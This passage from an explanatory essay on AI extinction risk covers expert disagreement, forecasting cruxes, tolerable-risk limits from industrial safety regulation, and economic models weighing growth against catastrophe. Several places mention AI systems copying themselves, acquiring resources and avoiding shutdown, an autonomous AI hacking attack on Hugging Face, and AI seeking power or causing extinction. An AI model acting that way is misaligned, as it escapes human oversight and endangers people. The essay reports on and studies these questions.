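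Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the other side's best arguments, their answers closely matched the ones that side gave. The sceptics stressed how many things would have to go wrong before 2100 and how hard it is to kill everyone. The concerned group stressed the difficulty of alignment and the incentives to rush. The researchers concede that a person can summarise an argument without appreciating its force, but the participants did know the other side's actual arguments.

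Such stubbornness isn't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, refers in its subtitle to exploring "the limits" of the method, whereas the earlier version referred to its "potential and pitfalls".

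### The questions that might have settled it

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. They made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer forecasts on four. For each, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of existential catastrophe if it happened.

The most promising crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, while the median concerned participant gave it 25%. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

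For the typical pair, the answer would settle little on average. Blake (an alias), a sceptic, put existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant, put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Blake's estimate would barely change and Yael's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 percentage points. If METR didn't find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Given the pair's combined 22% probability that METR finds them, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, down from 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure of disagreement, which gives a reduction of 5.35%. Most of the expected convergence comes from worried people lowering their estimates if nothing happens.

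Other questions mattered greatly to only one side. The median concerned participant would have lowered their estimate from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, halved theirs by 2030, but the median sceptic would not have changed their estimate at all. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Each group mainly wanted to know whether people like themselves would change their minds, which is roughly what one would expect when Aumann's assumption of mutual trust fails.

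Participants disagreed even about whether economic growth of more than 15% in a single year before 2070 would be evidence for or against existential catastrophe. Ten said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, and eight said less likely. Some took explosive growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others thought it would show that people had managed to control powerful AI.

Questions with a 2030 deadline can resolve early only as a yes, and none of the cruxes described here seems to have been announced as a yes so far. The METR question may be hard to settle even in 2030. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary found parts of the criteria confusing and thought one requirement was much harder to meet than the others. Another crux was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after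 it sought power. Autonomous hacking counts as seeking power, so the AI attack on Hugging Face in 2026 seems to meet that part of the test, but the answer also depends on what the developer did to the system afterwards.

### The next thousand years

The last row of the table shows the two groups much closer together. It covers AI-caused extinction, a halving of the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100 (35%), with 3% for the following century and 1% for the rest of the millennium. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20% for the same periods. (These are medians, so they need not add up to the median for the whole thousand years.)

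The two groups agree less than this suggests. The median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 0.02% among the sceptics and 12% in the other group. The sceptics gave the higher median, 4% against 2%, for a large fall in well-being by 2100 because people misuse AI. The groups broadly agree that AI may well do something terrible eventually, but they disagree about how likely it is to kill everyone soon. The timing also matters for policy, because a society can build systems now and study them for generations if it expects the danger in 2250, but not if it expects it by 2045.

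Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to different views on how long AI will take to far exceed humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it will remain to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The sceptics and the concerned group also began with different pictures of the world, which work like priors. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to long theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations, so the same argument persuaded one group much more than the other.

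Some of this disagreement may not matter for policy. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies. The two sides' median forecasts for roughly that event were 1% and 32%, so in this person's view both forecasts justify the same policy.

### Whether sceptics just don't know the arguments

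The sceptics in the collaboration had studied the case for concern, but many people who work on AI haven't. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found two clusters of views. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future systems won't have their own goals and that people can always turn them off. People in the other cluster see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

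Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The term means that agents with very different aims are likely to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The survey's abstract exaggerates respondents' unfamiliarity by saying that just 21% had heard of the term. Respondents who knew the literature were less dismissive. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

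Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the arguments, but the survey data support this only modestly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that belief (the square of the correlation). Unfamiliarity may not cause the scepticism, because people who already worry about AI have a reason to learn the vocabulary. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same survey to argue that worry comes from ignorance of how the systems work.

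The survey included a better test. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the readings had an effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, and a short reading can't teach much. The collaboration exposed its sceptics to far more material, and their median probability rose by 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity may well explain why some researchers quickly dismiss the subject, but it doesn't explain why people who know both sides' arguments still give probabilities that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

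### Selection and money

The choice of participants affects the results of both studies. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people because they disagreed, so the gap between the medians doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project, also recommended concerned participants and some of the sceptics' reading. In Field's survey, most of the safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship that also supported the research. There were very few of these researchers, and their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered the questions behind those scores.

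People on both sides also have money at stake. Someone with shares in an AI company gains if the public thinks the risk is small, and someone who lives on AI safety grants gains if funders think it is large. As a rough comparison, Field's survey measured agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated on a five-point scale, and industry respondents averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. If industry money were the main source of scepticism, industry respondents should have been much more sceptical than academics, and they weren't. Safety researchers were much less sceptical than either group, but people go into safety work because they are already worried, so the survey can't show whether their jobs made them more worried.

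Suspicion of someone's motives is a reason to give their estimate less weight, but it isn't evidence for the opposite view. If a company's employees would call AI safe whether or not it was, their reassurance isn't evidence that AI is safe or that it is dangerous. Some warnings also run against the speaker's interests. Coxon gave up his job, so the cynical explanation that talk of extinction advertises a powerful product fits him badly.

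Superforecasters have no obvious financial stake, but how they were selected also matters. Most of the evidence for their skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. On the tournament's resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Such contests reward people who are slow to expect upheaval. That habit should help them if AI develops like most things they have forecast, but it made their prediction of AI success at the Mathematical Olympiad ten years too late.

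## How much risk of death other fields tolerate, and what that implies for extinction

The risk limits for A, B and C were made up. Regulators of factories, aircraft and nuclear plants have published real ones, which are a natural place to look for a limit on AI risk. But these mostly cover one person's chance of dying in a year or an hour, and it takes some arithmetic to turn them into limits on the chance that everyone dies at once.

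### Acceptable, tolerable and unacceptable

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, sorts risks into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It rules out an unacceptable risk whatever the benefits, unless the risk can be reduced or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. A broadly acceptable risk is small enough that people treat it as trivial in daily life. A tolerable risk lies between the two. People put up with it to get something they want, such as a job or electricity, but expect it to be properly assessed, kept as low as reasonably practicable and reviewed periodically.

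HSE puts rough numbers on the boundaries for risk of death. A worker's risk becomes unacceptable above about 1 in 1,000 a year. For members of the public, who may have to bear a risk for the sake of society, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable for both groups. HSE treats these figures as guidelines, not rigid benchmarks. It is now moving the framework onto its website and does not intend to change the principles.

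B's limit of 1% looks lax compared with these figures. A 1% risk of extinction spread over ten years gives each person on Earth a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. That equals the limit for British workers in dangerous jobs, who are paid for their work, and is ten times the limit for the public. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years is more than 1% a year, over a hundred times the public limit.

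The official ceilings overstate the risk people tolerate in practice, because they "rarely bite", as HSE admits. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work. Even these dangerous industries stay well below the 1 in 1,000 that might be cited as the level society accepts.

How far employers must reduce risks depends mostly on a separate duty, which is to make them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment under which an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner may refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could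 kill 150 people would not. The rule can therefore require an employer to adopt a measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject.

If the same duty applied to AI, a company defending itself would have to show both that its risk was under the limit and that every safeguard it had rejected would have cost far more than it was worth.

### From one person's risk to everyone's

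Suppose AI has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone. Each person's risk is then one in a million a year, which is on the edge of broadly acceptable and about the same as the risk of death from electricity in Britain. But with about 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000 a year. To hold expected deaths to one a year, the yearly risk of extinction must be no more than 1 in 8 billion.

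Expected deaths don't distinguish extinction from many ordinary accidents. A one-in-a-million annual risk of extinction amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths a year. If electricity killed that many people worldwide each year, few would want to give it up. But those deaths would happen separately, every year, while the extinction risk would probably kill nobody for a very long time and then kill everybody. Limits on individual risk don't reflect this difference because they are meant to keep any one person from bearing too much risk.

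For large accidents, regulators use F-N curves. These plot F, how often an accident kills N or more people, against N, so that the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which advised inspectors of sites with major accident hazards until HSE withdrew it, extended this point along a curve with a slope of −1. On that curve ten times as many deaths require a tenth of the frequency, so F × N stays the same:

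F × N = 1/5,000 × 50 = 0.01

For 8 billion deaths, F is 0.01 divided by 8 billion, or about 1 in 800 billion a year. People who think one accident that kills a thousand is worse than a thousand accidents that kill one each would want a steeper curve. If ten times as many deaths required a hundredth of the frequency, the limit for extinction would be about 1 in 130 quintillion a year (a quintillion is a billion billion). The withdrawn guidance noted that research had questioned building this aversion into the mathematics, and favored using expected deaths alone.

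The guidance also valued each prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned ten as a possible upper limit on the ratio of costs to benefits. Removing a one-in-a-million yearly risk of extinction would prevent 8,000 expected deaths a year, worth about £13 billion, so the duty might require spending up to £130 billion a year. Yet for individual risks below one in a million, the guidance assumed that extra measures were not reasonably practicable. The duty could therefore require an enormous effort or almost none, depending on whether it is applied to each person's risk or to the total.

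These extrapolations deserve little trust. HSE warned that the 50-death criterion might not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and applying it to extinction multiplies the number of deaths by 160 million. The criterion is based on one government's judgment about Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames where ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a review in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. The paper adds that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from one another, so the popularity of "one in a million" isn't independent evidence that the figure is right.

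### The particle collider

The physicist Adrian Kent applied existing safety standards to an extinction risk that was almost certainly imaginary. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, smashes gold nuclei together. Before it started, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of exotic matter that would fuse with the nuclei around it until it consumed the Earth.

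Two teams of physicists gave theoretical reasons why this could not happen. They also used evidence from space to set an upper limit on the chance of disaster at RHIC. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon is still there and stars are not being destroyed at an unexpected rate. One team's main limit was 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life. The other's ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on its assumptions.

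In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied these bounds by a world population of 6 billion. A risk of 2 in 100 million comes to 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 comes to 60,000. He thought the authorities clearly would not have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

Kent assumes that losing many lives together is at least as bad as losing the same number one at a time, and that a gamble is no better than the average of its outcomes. If both assumptions hold, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as certainly killing 120, so anyone who would refuse to kill the 120 should refuse the gamble too.

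The physicists handled this part badly. One team wrote that its bound made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years. Over that time, or 50 million ten-year runs, a risk of 2 in 100 million per run adds up to about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The other team said a bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", then withdrew the claim after Kent criticised it. The leader of the panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

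Kent did not think that RHIC would kill 120 people, or anybody. A bound shows only that the risk is no higher than a certain figure, and he accepted that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. He objected to people citing the bounds as if they were reassuring on their own. Those bounds rest on the Moon having survived 4.5 billion years of natural high-energy collisions. Superintelligence has no comparable natural record, so nobody can get even a loose upper bound on its risk in this way.

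Kent also derived a much stricter limit from British policy on radioactive waste, which ruled out a risk above one in a million a year of an event that would kill about five people. That is five millionths of an expected death a year. Kent divided this by the world's population of 6 billion to get roughly 1 in 10¹⁵, and concluded that the yearly risk of killing everyone should be well below that. He then included future people. If 10 billion people at a time live for 100 years each, and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction today would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the number of people now alive. This lowers the limit by the same factor, to 1 in 10²². Kent conceded that this second step is "controversial in all sorts of ways".

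| Standard carried over to extinction | Highest yearly risk | Expected deaths a year among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's individual limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| HSE's "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| One expected death a year | 1 in 8 billion | 1 |
| HSE's 50-death criterion, extended | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |
| Kent, from radiation policy | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.000008 |
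| Kent, counting future lives | 1 in 10²² | Less than a trillionth |

The limits in this table differ by a factor of 10¹⁸, so "apply the standards of other industries" gives little guidance. Much of the gap comes from what each standard covers. Waste policy limits the risk from one facility, and the risks from a country's many facilities add up. The one-in-a-million figure for electricity covers the whole technology. Scaling up the waste rule gives a limit for extinction a billion times stricter than treating AI like electricity does. But if AI gets electricity's larger allowance, all AI companies and systems have to share it.

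The limits in the lower half of the table also make some of the disagreement about P(doom) irrelevant. If LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% covers a century, the yearly risk could be as high as one in a million, which is 8,000 times the limit that allows one expected death a year. Someone who held AI to that limit would need good evidence for an estimate far below 0.01% before going ahead.

Kent discussed several objections, including that he considered the risk but ignored the benefits of the research. He partly accepted this for the strictest limits, but pointed out that the argument about 120 deaths already allows for benefits, because RHIC would have had the same scientific value if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Another objection is that such limits would halt progress. Kent replied that more research before the collider started could almost certainly have tightened the bounds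 greatly, and that people should wait for specific examples of impossible demands before giving up on strict limits.

Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent found this irrational. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy if it argued that far more people die of natural causes. Anyone who believes Hubinger also can't use the test to justify building superintelligence now, since a risk of 1% a year is ten million times too high to pass.

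### Three in a million

One famous story suggests that scientists knowingly accepted a much larger risk than any collider posed. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might start a chain reaction that would burn the atmosphere or the oceans. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, for a 1959 magazine article. According to her, Compton said he would not have gone ahead if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. With today's population, a risk of three in a million means 24,000 expected deaths.

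The story contains two claims, that Compton had this limit and that somebody calculated the risk. The second is very doubtful. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, who wrote the Los Alamos analysis, argued from established physics that the reaction could not sustain itself. They gave no probability and, as Kent points out, nothing from which anyone could derive one. They did mention a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way, and recommended further work. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in that research, about the question. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

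Kent still thinks Compton said it, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look as if he had gambled with humanity. This is reasonable but weak evidence, since Compton died three years later and plenty of people let a magazine's mistakes stand. Even if Buck quoted him correctly, he was recalling a decision from 14 years earlier. The story may show what one eminent physicist considered a respectable limit for a weapon in wartime, but it is poor evidence that the project ever applied one.

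Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns on AI risk, revived the story in 2025. He urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of superintelligence before they build it, and called this probability the "Compton constant". The calculation it is named after probably never took place, but his request doesn't depend on that, because a company that tells the public its system will be safe should be able to show its reasoning.

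Compton's three in a million was a limit on acceptable risk, whereas Tegmark's Compton constant is an estimate of the risk. A company that calculated a constant of 5% would still have to decide whether 5% was too high. The physicists at Los Alamos also argued from well-tested theory that the disaster could not happen, which is more reassuring than a small probability. Nobody has a theory of superintelligence that could support such an argument.

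### Numerical limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, examined whether AI companies should adopt numerical risk thresholds, such as "no more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a man-made epidemic". The main alternative is a capability threshold, a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

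They favour risk thresholds in principle because these limit the harm itself, whereas a model's abilities are only a rough guide to harm. A dangerous ability may do little damage if few people want to misuse it or if society has good defences. Numerical thresholds would also let a company compare the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units and spend its safety budget consistently. Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

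The main objection to a firm limit is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably, partly because companies know their models while governments know more about terrorists. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. AI has so many uses that someone has to decide which harms count as the developer's responsibility. Setting the limit also requires judgments about the value of lives and of future generations, on which people disagree. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make these judgments, without stating them, each time they release a system.

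They compromise by using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a man-made epidemic caused with the model's help. Analysts think that 20 groups a year might attempt one, and that a model with a certain skill would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 100,000. The added risk is about 20 in 100,000, or 1 in 5,000, which is twice the limit. That skill therefore becomes a capability threshold, and a model that has it needs safeguards that at least halve the risk.

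Testing for the skill is easier than estimating the probability of an epidemic, but the threshold still depends on that estimate. If there are really 200 such groups, the safeguards are far too weak, and a precise test of the model's skill won't reveal the mistake. Koessler and colleagues accept that the estimates are poor, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the limits.

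Whoever sets a limit also has to specify what to compare the risk with. For dangers that exist anyway, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that AI adds. They warn against subtracting the risk from systems that competitors are expected to build, because each company could then behave recklessly partly on the grounds that the others will. In the earlier example, the cautious company's system carried a 10% risk of extinction and its rival's carried 12%. If the company subtracts the risk its rival would otherwise create, its own system counts as lowering the risk by two percentage points and passes any limit.

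### Asking experts and the public

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts what they thought of such limits. The researchers, from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 379 people in late 2024, and 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

On average, respondents supported HSE's general structure. They favored a limit above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), a lower level below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and, for risks between the two, a duty to adopt safeguards unless their costs are grossly disproportionate (0.90). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43).

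Respondents were much less sure where the numbers should come from. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6. They had reservations about whether other industries' limits apply to AI (0.82), worried that methods for estimating the risk are unreliable (1.23), and worried even more that companies would understate risks (1.44). The statement that a system over the limit may not be deployed scored exactly zero. So the average expert wanted a limit marking unacceptable risk but had no firm view on whether exceeding it should block a system's deployment. That position is odd, but it makes some sense for someone who doubts that anyone can tell when a system is over the limit.

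Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Their survey is also not independent support for Koessler and colleagues' scheme, because it used that paper's definition of a risk threshold and Schuett worked on both papers. More importantly, Schuett and colleagues never asked what probability of extinction, or of anything else, respondents would tolerate.

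The accompanying public consultation didn't include this question either. It posted six open-ended questions on an OECD website, mostly about the design of thresholds, and received answers from 45 self-selected people, at least three of whom had also taken the expert survey. Thirteen respondents discussed limits on probability and severity, and one complained that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". The answers are useful as a collection of objections, but they don't measure public opinion.

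A proper poll on the highest tolerable risk would need careful wording. Karger and colleagues found that the answer format can greatly change people's probability estimates, and the limits people state could be just as unstable. People might answer differently if asked whether they would accept a 0.01% chance of extinction than if asked whether they would accept 800,000 expected deaths, although the two are arithmetically the same. The experts in the survey gave more weight to input from the people most affected by a risk (1.04) than to input from the public (0.66), but for extinction the two groups are the same.

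### Whether the comparison is fair

Aviation has one of the strictest published limits. Koessler and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration wants failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can test parts until they break, and airlines fly so many hours that a serious mistake in the calculations is likely to show up in the accident record, after which the regulator can ground the aircraft. A first superintelligence would have no such record, and if it killed everyone, nobody could learn from the accident.

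HSE's framework requires more stringent measures as uncertainty grows, especially where the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations. A developer might say that holding to the standard under such uncertainty is unfair, since nobody could show compliance even if the system were perfectly safe. And uncertainty can't always be enough to forbid something, or no one could ever try anything new.

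Planes and reactors also have substitutes. American nuclear regulators compared the risks of nuclear power with those of coal, and a country that rejects a reactor design can still get electricity in other ways. If superintelligence could do things that nothing else can, refusing it would mean giving up more than refusing one reactor design does. How much more depends on how many of the benefits people could get from weaker and safer AI. Koessler and colleagues think that AI's benefits may be unlike those of any other industry, in which case copying another industry's risk limit won't be enough, and someone will have to weigh the harms against the benefits directly.

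Some of those benefits might be lives saved. HSE notes that electricity kills people every year but saves many more by providing light, heat and life support. If AI prevented more deaths from disease than the 8,000 a year expected from a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, a limit that counted only the deaths AI caused would lead to more deaths overall.

There are still reasons to be stricter about extinction, and the first is consent. HSE's limit for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them is ten times lower than its limit for workers, and nearly everybody exposed to an extinction risk from AI has that risk imposed on them. Public expectations can also lead to stricter rules even when the average death rate is low. Britain introduced compulsory licensing for adventure centres after four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993. It did so despite a low historic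 death rate because people expected a very high standard of care from those in charge of the young.

HSE goes further and says that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". Taken literally, this would forbid any AI project with a chance of extinction above zero. It would also forbid RHIC, unless someone could prove that the theory behind its safety was certainly right. Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable limit before the next risky experiment, rather than require zero risk. He also wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate.

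The comparison with electricity is also weaker because extinction is irreversible. A society that finds its wiring is deadlier than it thought can change the rules and rewire the houses, even if it set the first limit too high. Nobody could correct a limit for AI after extinction, so that limit needs a margin for error that the limits for factories and power stations never had to include.

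## Weighing economic growth against extinction

Safety limits for factories and reactors leave out most of what AI might add to people's lives. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs these gains against the possible deaths in one calculation. He imagines a planner who decides for everyone whether to use an AI that makes the economy grow much faster but might kill them all.

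### Putting a value on being alive

The planner needs a common unit for wealth and survival. Economists use utility, which here measures how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption (what a person spends on goods and services in a year). In the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones writes the utility of consumption c as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

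Death has a utility of zero. The coefficient of risk aversion, γ, determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. The constant ū sets the baseline value of being alive, and Jones chooses it to match American estimates of what a life is worth, typically $250,000 per year of life. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

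If today's consumption is set to 1, matching that ratio requires ū to be 6 with logarithmic utility, 7 when γ is 2, and 6.5 when γ is 3. All three utility curves then start at 6 and separate as people get richer.

| Consumption, compared with today | Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 55 times as much | 10 | 6.98 | 6.5 |
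| Infinite | Infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. When γ is 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next adds 0.25, and even infinite consumption would add only 1. In that case, life at today's American standard of living already provides six-sevenths of the utility it would provide with infinite consumption.

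### A risk for every year that AI runs

In Jones's simpler model, a planner chooses how long to run AI. Each year it runs raises consumption by 10% and carries some probability of extinction. To keep the mathematics easy, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors' consumption then stays constant. He tries yearly risks of 1% and 2%, which he calls "completely made up".

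Suppose utility is logarithmic and the yearly risk of extinction from AI is 1%. Another year of AI adds about 0.1 to utility. When utility is 6, the expected loss from extinction is 0.06, which is less than the gain, so the planner switches the AI on. As people get richer, they have more to lose. Once utility reaches 10, the expected loss is 0.1, about the same as the gain, and the planner stops.

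By then the AI has run for 40 years, consumption is 55 times higher, and the total risk of extinction is 33%. A 67% chance of a utility of 10 gives an expected utility of 6.7, about 12% more than the 6 from leaving the AI off, so the planner accepts the risk.

When γ is 2, the benefit of each further year shrinks much faster. The planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. When γ is 3, the planner stops after about two and a half years, at a risk of 2%.

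If the yearly risk is 2%, the first year brings a loss of 0.12 and a gain of 0.1, so the planner never switches the AI on, whichever curve applies. The one-in-three result therefore depends on the yearly risk being close to 1%, since doubling it lowers the acceptable total risk from 33% to zero.

### A single risk at the start

In Jones's richer model, all the extinction risk comes at the moment people adopt the AI. Consumption grows by 10% a year if they adopt it and survive, compared with 2% if they never adopt it. The planner adds up everyone's utility in all future years, giving later years less weight. The highest acceptable risk is the break-even risk, 1 − V0/V1, where V0 is the value of the future without AI and V1 is its value if people adopt AI and survive.

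When γ is 2, Jones's formula gives V0 = 325 and V1 = 341.7, so the cut-off is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. The table shows his other results, including those for a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite immediately.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
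| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite wealth hardly changes how much risk is worth accepting when γ is 2 or 3, because 10% growth already provides most of the possible gain from consumption. With exactly logarithmic utility, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

He summarised these findings in a 2025 talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, and put the cut-off at "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3. The working paper supports that when γ is 3, but its figure when γ is 2 is more than twice as high.

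### Longer lives

The cut-offs rise steeply if AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. A second century of life is worth about as much as the first, whereas extra wealth is worth much less to someone who is already rich. Jones says that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since people who die of cancer and people killed by AI both lose the rest of their lives.

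Longer lives account for nearly all of this result. If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%, Jones's formula would give a cut-off of about 26% when γ is 2. Adding 10% growth raises it only to 29%.

The result also depends on there being no safer way to lengthen lives. If a weaker medical AI could halve the death rate without any risk of extinction, the planner would compare the dangerous system with a world where people already lived longer, and the cut-off would fall to about 4%. In his talk, Jones raised the possibility of concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research, and his model gives a strong reason to try that first.

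### How much to spend on lowering the risk

The talk presented Jones's 2025 paper of the same title, in which he assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

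The model also needs to include how well spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, half of which no amount of spending can remove. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the total risk to 0.75%. The planner increases spending until another dollar spent on safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. The best amount is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation counts only the interests of people alive today.

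How much the planner spends depends heavily on the assumed risk. The planner spends 23.2% of GDP if the risk is 2% and 8.3% if it is 0.5%. With the other baseline values unchanged, the planner spends nothing if the risk is below about 0.25%. Jones's planner would therefore spend nothing if LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% were right.

Jones has no data on how much each dollar spent reduces the risk, so he ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values for the effectiveness of spending, the value of life, the time available and a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

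The talk ended with the more modest claim that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, is easy to justify. This claim is more persuasive than the 8.1% average because it requires much less confidence that anyone would know how to spend the money.

### Growth that requires a takeover

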